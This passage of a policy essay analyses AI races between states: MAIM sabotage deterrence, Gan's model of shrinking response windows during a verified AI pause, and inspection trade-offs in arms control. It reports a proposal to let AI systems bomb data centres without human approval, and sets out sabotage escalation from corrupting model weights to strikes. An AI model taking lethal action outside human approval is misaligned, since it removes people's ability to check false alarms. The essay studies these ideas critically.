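If the stronger state knows only its own capability, it chooses the same level of safety however capable its rival is. If it can see that the rival is close behind, it gives up most of its safety to stay ahead, and if it can see that the rival is far behind, it can be careful. With these figures, knowing the rival's capability adds to the risk whenever the weaker state has more than about 53% of the stronger one's capability.

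Which condition is safer, averaged over all possible pairs, depends on m. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, full knowledge is safer when m is below 6 and riskier when it is above 6. In a perfectly decisive race with their settings, the formulas give a risk of about 49% in both conditions. If capabilities can vary about twice as widely, from 0 to 3, the risk is 27% when both states know both capabilities and 13% when each knows only its own. Secrecy is safer there because it leads to disaster only when both states are weak, which is rare, while full knowledge is dangerous when the two are similar in strength, which is more common.

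Emery-Xu and colleagues match each situation to a historical case. The Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, with the Americans close behind, and a hurried space race followed. South Africa hid its bombs and set off no such race. The Americans raced to build missiles because they thought they were far behind and could not check. Most states, by contrast, openly accept under the NPT that they are far behind the nuclear powers and don't try to catch up. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it. Neither superpower had any reason to race South Africa, and the missile build-up was dangerous because of the number of missiles, not because engineers skimped on safety.

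Their account of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build the atomic bomb, is better evidence about decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the government funded the project heavily. The race had been slow because people doubted that anyone could build a bomb, and uncertainty about Germany's progress drove it on. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

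Emery-Xu and colleagues also count the first atomic test in 1945 as a case of putting speed ahead of safety, because the physicist Edward Teller had feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. That example is doubtful because, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the physicist Arthur Compton had set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and the scientists went ahead after calculating that the real risk was lower.

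The model leaves out attack, so it can't show whether a state that discovers a close AI rival would sabotage that rival rather than race. The model does cover races in which the loser's work can also cause a disaster, as an unsafe AI project might before it is overtaken. In these races, both states cut safety further, because each gets less protection from its own caution.

### Gradual gains and abrupt advantage

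How decisive AI is depends on whether a small lead can quickly become a large one. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with national security leaders, compares two possibilities. In one, capability improves gradually as a country adds resources. In the other, it jumps, so the first country to cross some threshold gains a decisive advantage.

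They imagine a country that leads in AI and another that is permanently behind. The leader can race ahead or agree to keep the two roughly level. The weaker country can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI. If the leader's gains are gradual, waiting does the weaker country little harm and an attack would do it more. If the gains are abrupt, the weaker country may prefer the damage from a war now to the harm it would suffer later.

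The weaker country doesn't know whether gains will be gradual or abrupt, and even a small chance of an abrupt gain may be enough to provoke it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that retaliation for an attack would do it 5 units of harm, and that falling behind would do it 2 units if gains are gradual and 40 if they are abrupt. If an attack is certain to work, attacking has a lower expected harm than waiting when the chance of an abrupt gain is above about 8%. If an attack has only an even chance of working, that threshold rises to about 21%. Doubt about speed can therefore provoke an attack even when nobody thinks an abrupt gain is likely, much as doubt about what a latent state will build can.

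Steady growth in computing could also produce sudden military effects. Pruet and colleagues give the example of planning in military situations that contain traps, which are moves that look good until several steps later. An AI that plans five steps ahead will fall into a trap that takes six steps to spring, but planning one step further would let it avoid the trap. A country whose planning improves gradually may therefore suddenly become able to set traps its rival can't detect.

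Another of their examples is slower but could be worse. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, a century of progress at the old rate would arrive by 2040. Several countries rely on their missile submarines staying hidden, and the United States is building a new fleet meant to serve for decades. They add that AI might make such discoveries inside a small data centre that outsiders have almost no way of observing.

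In February 2026, when the paper appeared, they still considered it an open question whether AI could make novel discoveries of this kind. By October OpenAI's unreleased model had done so in mathematics, where a proof is complete once someone has checked it. A weapon takes longer because, as Fearon stresses, even a brilliant design needs factories, trained crews and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. He also thinks that no AI could make a disarming nuclear strike reliable, because the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, in an operation it could never rehearse. If he is right, a country with secure nuclear weapons could survive falling behind in AI, and would have much less reason to attack. In the example above, this would lower the 40. If it fell to 5 or below, the weaker country would never attack, however sure it was that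 gains would be abrupt.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe about AI rather than on what it can actually do. He advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military power AGI will bring, but doubts that Washington could control the message, because AI companies have a strong incentive to make big promises to investors.

### The period before general AI

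Two other essays in the collection disagree about whether speed is dangerous. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the danger lies in the long period before AGI arrives, when governments don't know their rivals' capabilities, intentions or limits. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Because a longer period leaves more chances for a mistake, she favours getting through it quickly and in view of other countries. She thinks AGI itself could then help leaders foresee how a crisis would unfold.

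Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks the danger is how quickly the balance in AI could change. Nuclear rivals had years to work out ideas such as mutual deterrence and set up ways of talking to each other, whereas the AI balance could shift within weeks or months. A state that thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons may feel it has to strike first, even on incomplete information. Brundage also argues that competition leads companies to cut corners, and cites shorter safety testing before model releases.

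Kreps's argument assumes that rival governments and companies can follow progress through published test results, the scale of training and other signs of capability. Companies have provided only some of this information. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, chose when to reveal their unreleased models. If rivals cannot see these signs, a faster race would shorten the dangerous period but give governments less time to correct a mistaken estimate.

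Kreps expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress in 2026 has been much closer to his forecast, so the uncertain period will probably be shorter than she feared but harder to manage.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection, are less worried. They expect the major powers to reach important milestones at nearly the same time. They also think a country with a temporary lead would have less reason to act drastically, because it would be unsure how large the lead was or how long it would last. Their essay assumes both points and doesn't try to prove them. The weaker country may also be unsure how large the lead is, and the leader's hesitation would do little to reassure a rival that can't see it.

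Uncertainty about speed can also lead governments to do nothing. Pruet and colleagues suggest that it may have created a period of "false stability", in which adapting seems premature because nobody knows whether it will be necessary. They argue that a country is less likely to strike if it believes it has time to respond, but this belief keeps the peace only until it proves wrong.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

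A government that knew its rival's models and rate of progress would still have to guess what the rival meant to do. The same training run can produce a better chatbot, a better planner of cyberattacks or both. Kreps draws here on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that states assume the worst when they can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones, and then make each other less safe.

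Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states respond to this fear with a standing threat of sabotage. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A rival that built it and kept control of it could dominate everyone else, and the result could be just as bad if the rival lost control. A state facing either danger would sabotage the project before it was finished, and every other state can anticipate this. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

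They describe a series of escalating measures that starts with spying. The next step is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders corrupt a model's weights or training data. After that come open cyberattacks on power and cooling, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. A state could try to protect its project by building it underground, but they estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and insiders and hackers could still get in. For these reasons, they think MAIM already describes the relationship between the AI powers and needs no treaty to bring it about.

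Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is only loosely comparable to mutual assured destruction. Nuclear retaliation punishes an attack that has already happened, whereas MAIM is meant to stop a rival from finishing an AI project. It is closer to the threat of attack on Iran's enrichment plants. The success of both depends on detecting the project, judging when it has gone too far, and being able to stop it without starting a larger war.

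### What ambiguity does to the threat

The threat of sabotage deters a secret bid for dominance only if the rival is likely to notice the project and stop it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the bid is worth 10 if it succeeds and −4 if a rival sabotages it. The bid is worthwhile unless the chance of successful sabotage is above about 71%. If the rival has a 90% chance of noticing the project in time, and its sabotage would then work 90% of the time, the overall chance is 81% and the threat deters. If secrecy cuts the chance of noticing to 60%, the overall chance falls to 54% and the bid becomes worthwhile. If success were worth 100, the chance of successful sabotage would have to exceed 96% to deter the bid. The threat is therefore least reliable when the prize is greatest, which is the situation it is meant for.

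Hendrycks and colleagues are confident that states can see enough of rivals' AI projects. They write that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies, and that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres. The evidence on data centres is weaker than this suggests, because Epoch AI's survey misses many of them. Spying on companies is more promising because, unlike satellite imagery, it can reveal what a training run is for.

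It is also hard to judge when a project has gone too far. Hendrycks and colleagues most fear fully automated AI research. They imagine 10,000 copies of a model, each working 100 times as fast as a human researcher, and calculate that even a tenfold overall speed-up would compress a decade of progress into a year. But companies already use AI for much of their research, and no visible line separates heavy use from full automation. A government that can't tell whether its rival has fully automated its research will either sabotage too late or sabotage harmless projects.

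Sabotaging harmless projects also weakens the threat. Schelling said that a threat contains a promise, in this case to leave a state alone if it holds back, and wrongful sabotage breaks that promise. In the example above, with an 81% chance of successful sabotage, a bid for dominance loses 1.34 on average. A state that holds back loses 4 whenever its rival wrongly sabotages it. If that happens more than about a third of the time, holding back is worse on average than bidding, and the threat pushes the state into the race it was supposed to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this danger and want rivals to separate destabilising projects from ordinary services. They suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would examine a developer's code and report only whether the developer had kept to its declared limits.

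The threatened action also has to be believable and limited. They prefer cyberattacks to missiles, and point out that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide sabotage as an ordinary fault. But deterrence requires everyone to know that sabotage will follow, and a victim that blames a software bug doesn't learn this. A developer whose training run fails by accident may also blame a rival and retaliate. They want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, and hope that this will keep states from misreading an attack, but it could equally lead states to suspect sabotage whenever something breaks.

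### Critics and replies

Mueller doubts that a state could sabotage a rival's AI projects with an attack that is both small and effective. The American AI industry is so large and spread out that crippling it would take more than a few small attacks, and the attacks that are easiest to hide probably do the least damage. He also thinks that threatening to retaliate in kind might not deter a state that is losing the race, because it would gladly give up its own AI projects if the leader lost its more valuable ones. China might not want to sabotage American projects, since it could let the United States make the advances first and then copy them.

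Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* divides the theory of mutual sabotage into four claims. The first is that superintelligence leads to world domination, with an advantage that could overcome even nuclear-armed states. Fearon's essay argues instead that nuclear weapons would still protect their owners. If this is right, a state has much less reason to attack its rival's data centres, and its threat to do so is harder to believe.

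A LessWrong post, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, objects that MAIM doesn't settle into a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy, and that its uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely. The claim about equilibrium is too strong. Any game with a finite number of players and choices has at least one Nash equilibrium, although the players may have to choose at random. But an equilibrium doesn't guarantee stability. Suppose one state would race only when its rival wasn't ready to sabotage it, and the rival would sabotage only when that state was racing. The equilibrium would then involve some racing and some sabotage.

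Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) maintained that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any project they saw as an imminent danger to their survival, and that the right stabilising measures would affect what followed. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a forecast, since governments have bombed nuclear plants over lesser threats. It is a weaker argument that MAIM would be stable, because rivals would have to negotiate some of the measures that Hendrycks proposed with Schmidt and Wang, including inspections, limits on fortifying data centres and a shared understanding of the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage itself gives states the leverage to demand inspections, and that the standoff only has to last until verification improves.

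Drexler hopes that ambiguity will make states hold back because they can't tell who would win, while Hendrycks and colleagues, who defend MAIM, warn that rumours alone can convince a state that its rival is about to bid for dominance. Their advice on data centres also conflicts with Mueller's, because MAIM works only if each side's projects stay exposed to attack, while he recommends that the United States reduce the weak points in its AI industry that might invite one. He doubts that the United States could make its AI industry vulnerable enough to reassure China, because the industry is so large, has so many duplicate parts and is mostly privately owned.

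## How much time a state has to answer a secret AI advance

Hendrycks and Khoja defend the threat of sabotage partly as a way to hold AI rivals in check until they can verify an agreement. But a state gains little from discovering a rival's secret advance after the rival has overtaken it. The time it has before then is its response window. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how long that window would be if two AI powers agreed to pause, and finds that it shrinks even if both keep their word. His calculation is the closest AI counterpart to a nuclear breakout estimate.

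### The agreement that Gan tests

Gan takes his example from Plan A. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the plan in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's writing, describes how the deal would work. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones, of which the group behind the plan expects them to find 98.5%. Each would move its chips to licensed data centres that the other can audit. Training would stop, then resume under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In about 2035 they would pause at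 the level of the best human experts and put those AIs to work on making more advanced AI safe, then restart in 2040.

Throughout the AI 2040 scenario, companies have to publish their algorithms. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the scenario's enforcement plan, called mutually assured compute destruction. Under this plan, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so that each government's compute is within easy reach of its rival's forces.

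### How a follower catches up

Gan models two countries that start six months apart. The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and through diffusion, meaning what it gains from the leader's published methods, models and secrets. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the gap G each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

If the leader halts, the gap shrinks by a + δG a month. Closing a small piece of it, dG, takes dG ÷ (a + δG) months, and adding up the pieces until nothing is left gives the catch-up time:

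T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

Suppose a follower is 100 units behind the leader, its own research gains 3.4 units a month, and diffusion closes 13.2% of the remaining gap each month. It starts by gaining 16.6 units a month and would close the gap in six months at that rate, so it is six months behind. Once the leader halts, the follower closes about 69 units in the first six months but needs another six for the remaining 31, because there is less left to copy. The leader therefore has a year before the follower catches up.

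AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the American lead is four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms. Gan chose δ and a to match these estimates, which implies that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, though nobody has measured that share. In the simple formula, a one-year catch-up implies a share of 94% if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight.

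The formula holds the follower's research speed constant, but the agreement in Gan's model pauses research while data centre construction continues. He assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later therefore starts from the same point but moves faster. Its catch-up time is 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.61 months after a year and 5.74 months after two. Inspectors who needed ten months to discover cheating would do so before the follower caught up if it cheated at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

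### The two limits on monitoring

Gan then asks whether both countries would join such a pause and keep to it. He defines the intensity of monitoring, m, as the average number of findings per month it would produce if one country were cheating. A country that keeps the agreement gets a payoff C, one that cheats without the other responding gets T, and both get R if they race.

The payoffs come from invented inputs. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control of advanced AI is worth another 4, which they expect to split evenly unless one advances alone. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Each country's payoff is therefore C = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and R = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1 if both advance, while a country that advances alone gets T = 0.8 × 5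 − 0.8 = 3.2.

If the response window is w months, the chance that monitoring finds nothing in time is e^(−mw). A cheat that escapes discovery gets T, and one that is discovered faces a race and gets R. Cheating does not pay if

C ≥ e^(−mw) T + (1 − e^(−mw)) R

which rearranges to

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)]

Here ξ is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. Deterrence requires 0.032 findings a month with a 12-month window, and more with a shorter one.

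The other limit is what the countries will pay. If each unit of monitoring costs a country η, it will join only if C − ηm is at least R, so

m ≤ (C − R)/η

Gan sets η at 27, so the highest rate either country will accept is 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556 findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed, as a share of the most either country will pay | Gain over racing after paying for it |
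|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 57% | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 67% | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 80% | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 97% | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 120% | −0.30 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost each country more than it gains from the pause. Even before then, the two conditions only make cooperation possible, and both countries will race if each expects the other to.

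Gan's deterrence condition can also be met when most attempts to cheat would succeed. At the minimum intensity that meets it, monitoring catches only 32% of attempts in time, which is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. Even the most intensive monitoring that either country would pay for catches only 49% in time at the start of the pause. A government that cared more about not being overtaken than about its rival's incentives would probably reject such a treaty.

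### What moves the date

| Change to the main example | Last month at which the pause is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has the leader's compute | Never |

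Halving the cost of monitoring halves the critical window to 3.45 months, while doubling the cost raises it to 13.79 months, which is longer than the window at the start. The limit is 31.8 months because Gan's pause lasts three years, and a state that began cheating later than that could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

Matched safety research helps by making the pause more valuable. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the risk of a catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Gan applies that cut to the 10% risk in the game, which raises C to 2.6 and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months.

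A follower with as much compute as the leader relies on its own research, which does not slow as the gap closes. It catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either country will pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could begin, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months. If the two countries are also equal in capability, a country that cheats is ahead immediately, and whether the pause is supportable depends on how large a lead it needs. The pause is never supportable if six months of full-speed progress is decisive, but it is supportable until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes twelve months.

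### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and his results depend heavily on them. If control of advanced AI were worth 8 instead of 4, C and T would both rise, but T would rise more. The critical window would become 8.9 months, and the last date would fall to about month 11. A government that values control of advanced AI more highly is therefore harder to keep in an agreement, even though it also has more to lose from a race.

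A greater risk of catastrophe doesn't necessarily help either. The game uses a 40% risk for a race, but Gan's simulation of the same scenario uses 80%. At that level, restarting would be worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2 to a country that discovered cheating, and waiting would be worth at least 0. The country would rather let its rival win, so its threat to restart isn't credible, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable. Using the simulation's risks, Gan finds that cooperation can be supported only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

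The six-month doubling of compute is faster than recent growth, since Epoch AI estimates that new capacity doubles about every nine months. Gan reports that the date would fall to month 10.9 if compute doubled every three months, but gives no figure for nine. Solving his equations again with a nine-month doubling, fitted to the same six-month lead and one-year catch-up time, gives a date of about month 27.

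Plan A assumes even slower growth during its pause. According to figures quoted in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, its compute grows about fivefold a year until 2033, but only by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034 to 2040. In the middle of that range, compute doubles every 18 months, and by the same calculation Plan A lasts until about month 51 of the 60-month pause its designers want. But the plan also makes the two countries much more alike. Companies publish their algorithms, and by 2040 the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%, so the plan's later years look more like Gan's contest between near equals, in which the agreement may never be supportable.

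Gan assumes that every finding is true and that both governments see it. If monitoring produced one false finding every 100 months on average, there would be a 30% chance of at least one during a three-year pause. The prescribed response to a finding is to restart development. Missing evidence is as serious a problem. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate would be about a third of the country's compute. The commentator Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that, by Plan A's own assessment, many of the verification systems it needs do not yet exist.

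The most important assumption may be that a country loses its position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day while the leader waits out all 36 months passes the leader. But it then has nobody to copy, and at equal capability its own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed. The leader restarts, retakes the lead and still reaches expert-level AI first, at month 39.6. The follower benefits from cheating only if it can use its temporary lead, for example to disable the leader's data centres. If only finishing first matters, monitoring has nothing to deter in the main example.

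Gan also holds the leader's window at 12 months, although China would worry about a secret American advance at least as much as the United States would worry about a Chinese one. If the leader's breakout also gets faster as compute grows, and a year of full-speed progress would be decisive, the date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

Month 18.9 is therefore an illustration, as Gan says. His finding that the window shrinks during a pause is much more robust. It requires only that the follower's research speeds up as its compute grows, and it holds in every variation he tries, though the date changes a great deal.

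### Why a year of warning lasted longer for uranium

The 2015 Iran deal also aimed for about a year's warning, but it capped centrifuges and uranium, so the breakout time would stay roughly the same for as long as Iran complied. Gan's pause limits what countries do with their chips but not how many they have, so the warning time shrinks as they add chips, even if they all comply. The Iran deal would have had the same problem if it had let Iran keep installing centrifuges as long as they stayed switched off.

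A treaty could imitate the Iran deal by capping compute. In Gan's model, the window would then stop shrinking. Forethought favours starting this way, with a ban on new data centres and chip factories while AI advances slowly through better software. The drawback is that software, unlike chips, leaks. One of Plan A's designers replies in *Additional research for Plan A* that they chose to expand compute and hold back algorithms because algorithms would spread to hidden projects. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, raise the more drastic idea of dismantling the AI chip supply chain to lengthen breakout time, and list how long breakout time needs to be as an open question.

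Monitoring is also far looser in Gan's example. At the lowest intensity that deters cheating at the start of the pause, the average wait for a finding is 31 months, compared with the IAEA's goal of one month for highly enriched uranium. Cutting the average wait to one month would cost 18 times as much as either country would gain from the pause. This result depends as much on the invented monitoring cost as on any fact about AI, but in his example inspection would have to become far cheaper to match the nuclear standard.

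### When AI does the research

In Gan's model, a cheating state speeds up by acquiring more chips. AI that can do AI research could shorten a breakout without more chips by finding algorithms that need less compute.

By the breakout formula used earlier for data centres, a hidden cluster of 20,000 chips would need 145 days for a training run now and 24 days after a year of better algorithms. If AI researchers found that year's improvements in a month, the whole effort would take less than two months. This estimate is optimistic for the cheating state, because the AI researchers need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments. Barnett and Scher treat it as unsettled how much algorithmic progress depends on compute. If it depends heavily, a small hidden project would stay slow however capable its AIs are.

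Plan A estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute before the deal began without giving the United States clear evidence of it. The median estimate, before allowing for later detection, is about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, more than Colossus 2 has now. By the same formula, that many chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two days.

Astral Codex Ten nevertheless reports the designers' estimate that a project limited to the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs. That estimate depends heavily on which models the project starts with. The designers advise against publishing the weights of frontier models because a hidden project with a sufficiently capable one would probably move very fast. In their scenario's default trajectory, AI goes from outperforming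 the best human experts to superintelligence in two months. For the same reason, one designer considers hidden projects much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has automated coding.

So the decade of warning would depend on keeping the strongest models from the hidden project. Plan A's pause makes this both harder and more important. Gan starts his pause when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, whereas Plan A pauses when AI reaches the level of top experts. In Gan's calibration, research at that level goes ten times as fast on the same compute.

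Forethought expects the combination of expert-level AI and idle chips to be worse still. It cites the Plan A group's estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, though Gan's assumption about research speed would make it only about three times as fast. On the higher estimate, the hundredfold growth in compute by 2033 would shorten a year-long explosion to about two weeks, and a further hundredfold by 2040 would shorten it to less than a day. A single secret project could then have superintelligence within a week, and detection that took several days might come too late. This risk is smaller if a shortage of compute would prevent a software-driven explosion, but Forethought argues that the chips built up during the pause could then make one possible.

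In Gan's example, a response window of half a month would require 0.77 findings a month to deter cheating, about fourteen times the most that either country would pay for. A state would also have to respond within that window. Plan A relies on destroying the cheat's data centres, but Forethought doubts that a government would do this, since it would expect to lose its own in return. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would prevent governments from hesitating, but also from checking whether the alarm was false.

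## Why ambiguity and verified AI agreements pull against each other

Gan treats monitoring as an expense that each country will accept as long as the pause is worth more to it. But inspectors who can tell whether a data centre is training a banned model will probably also learn where its power comes in and how its owner trains models, and they might learn enough to steal one. Even a state with nothing to hide might therefore be afraid to let inspectors in, and a state that benefits from its rivals' doubts about its AI would lose that benefit by doing so.

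Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this danger is the main obstacle to arms control. The access that proves a state is complying can also show its rival how to defeat it. A state could remove the fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why arms control is rare, by admitting enough inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that states rarely do so because of this trade-off between transparency and security.

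### How much inspection a deal can bear

In their model, one state can arm and the other monitors it. In each period the monitoring state either offers a division of whatever the two dispute or resorts to conflict, which can mean war, sanctions, a coup or an arms race. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to pay for arms. It has no reason to cheat secretly on a deal if

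δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here k is the cost of one period of arming, λ is the chance that it succeeds, and τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states save by avoiding conflict, W is what the cheating state could get once armed, V is what it gets if the deal collapses, and δ is the weight each state puts on the next period. The left side is what the cheating state risks losing, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

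Suppose, with invented figures, that the disputed issues are worth a total of 10. If the deal collapses, the two states fight, which leaves the monitoring state with 5 and the other with 3, so S is 10 − 5 − 3 = 2. A period of arming costs the cheat 0.1 and has a 20% chance of success, which would be worth 9 to it. With δ at 0.9, the deal holds only if τ, the chance of detection, is at least 43%. If satellites and spies provide only a 25% chance, the monitoring state also needs inspectors.

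Inspectors raise the chance of detection, but what they learn also makes conflict more attractive to the monitoring state. The inspected state can protect itself by expelling them and arming openly. Both states must prefer a deal to these alternatives. In the example, this is possible only if the monitoring state's payoff from conflict is at most about 5.9. If each additional 10 percentage points of detection shifts 0.2 of the value of a conflict from the inspected state to the monitoring state, any detection rate between 49% and 71% will support a deal. If each 10 points shifts 0.5, no detection rate will, because the deal needs a rate of 73% and the inspected state can't safely allow more than 43%.

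If inspection revealed no secrets, some level of it would always support a deal, however fast the inspected state could arm. With perfect monitoring, the rival would see any cheating at once and could respond as it would have without a deal. Gan's shrinking response window therefore does not by itself rule out an agreement, but it raises the amount of monitoring an agreement needs. The agreement fails when that much monitoring is too expensive or reveals too many secrets. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

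### Palaces, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq's Special Security Organisation both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam Hussein, who lived in palaces large enough to conceal weapons work. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to places like these. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

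This account, which draws on the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, contradicts the American investigators who concluded that Saddam kept up doubt about his weapons mainly to deter Iran. Koblentz found no evidence for their view and much against it. Both motives would have led to the same refusals, but they call for different remedies. Inspectors whom Saddam trusted could have eased his fear of a coup, but no inspectors could have publicly reassured Washington while leaving Tehran uncertain. Coe and Vaynman go too far when they conclude that, without this trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and avoided the 2003 war. The United States invaded while inspectors were reporting no sign of a revived nuclear programme.

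Between the wars, the great powers could limit large warships without inspectors because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and newspapers could follow its progress. Armies and air forces could grow much faster, since a state could call up trained civilians and convert commercial aircraft factories. France wanted inspections. Britain refused, partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it did not want the French, who relied on a British guarantee, to see what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". States have reason to hide weakness as well as strength, and an AI developer whose latest model has disappointed may resist inspection for the same reason.

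In the Cold War, satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, which made the first strategic arms limits possible without inspectors. Intermediate-range missiles travelled on mobile launchers, so limits on them required on-site inspections. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 provided for more limited inspections. At a factory that still made permitted missiles, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked.

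Coe and Vaynman chose these cases for their differences rather than at random, and other causes also worked against the agreements that failed. The strongest evidence comes from cases where the same rivals changed their minds. The two superpowers rejected intrusive inspections in the early 1980s but accepted redesigned ones a few years later, after each decided it would give away less than it had feared.

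### What inspectors of AI would learn

Visits to data centres would reveal less in the United States than in China, because analysts already map many US sites from satellite images and building permits, while China publishes less. Visits would still help an attacker choose targets. Iran raises this objection to inspections of its bombed sites, and AI developers could do the same if rivals are preparing to sabotage each other's data centres.

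Training records include the code, the data, the order in which a developer used them, and saved copies of the unfinished model. A rival that read them would learn how to train a similar model. In Gan's calibration, most of a follower's initial progress comes from the leader, so inspections that revealed the leader's methods would shorten the window they were meant to protect. A leader inspecting a follower would learn much less about training. The American government would therefore probably object most to showing records, and the Chinese government to opening sites.

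A nuclear inspector can weigh a can of plutonium and leave it where it was, but an inspector who copies a model's weights has the whole model.

Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be easier in a country with a free press, at sites that civilian companies own. American data centres fit that description, though their owners guard commercial secrets and their customers' data. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses depend on how easily inspectors can distinguish the two uses and on how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. Both factors make AI difficult, because inspectors need to see more when the uses are harder to tell apart, and they will see more secrets when the technology is more deeply embedded.

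### The four things a verifier would have to establish

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the United States and China could check each other's compliance if either used the full resources of a state to cheat. To enforce limits on frontier training, each would have to know how many chips the other has, how it uses its declared chips, whether it has undeclared sites, and what its unreleased models can do.

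Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, hidden sites may be hard to find, and developers are learning to spread one training run over several places. Inspectors could record the chips at a starting date and then check with cameras that none leave, using existing technology. Chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the time each reply takes indicates the chip's distance from that server. This would reveal only roughly where a chip is, but anyone who extracted its secret key could fake the answer.

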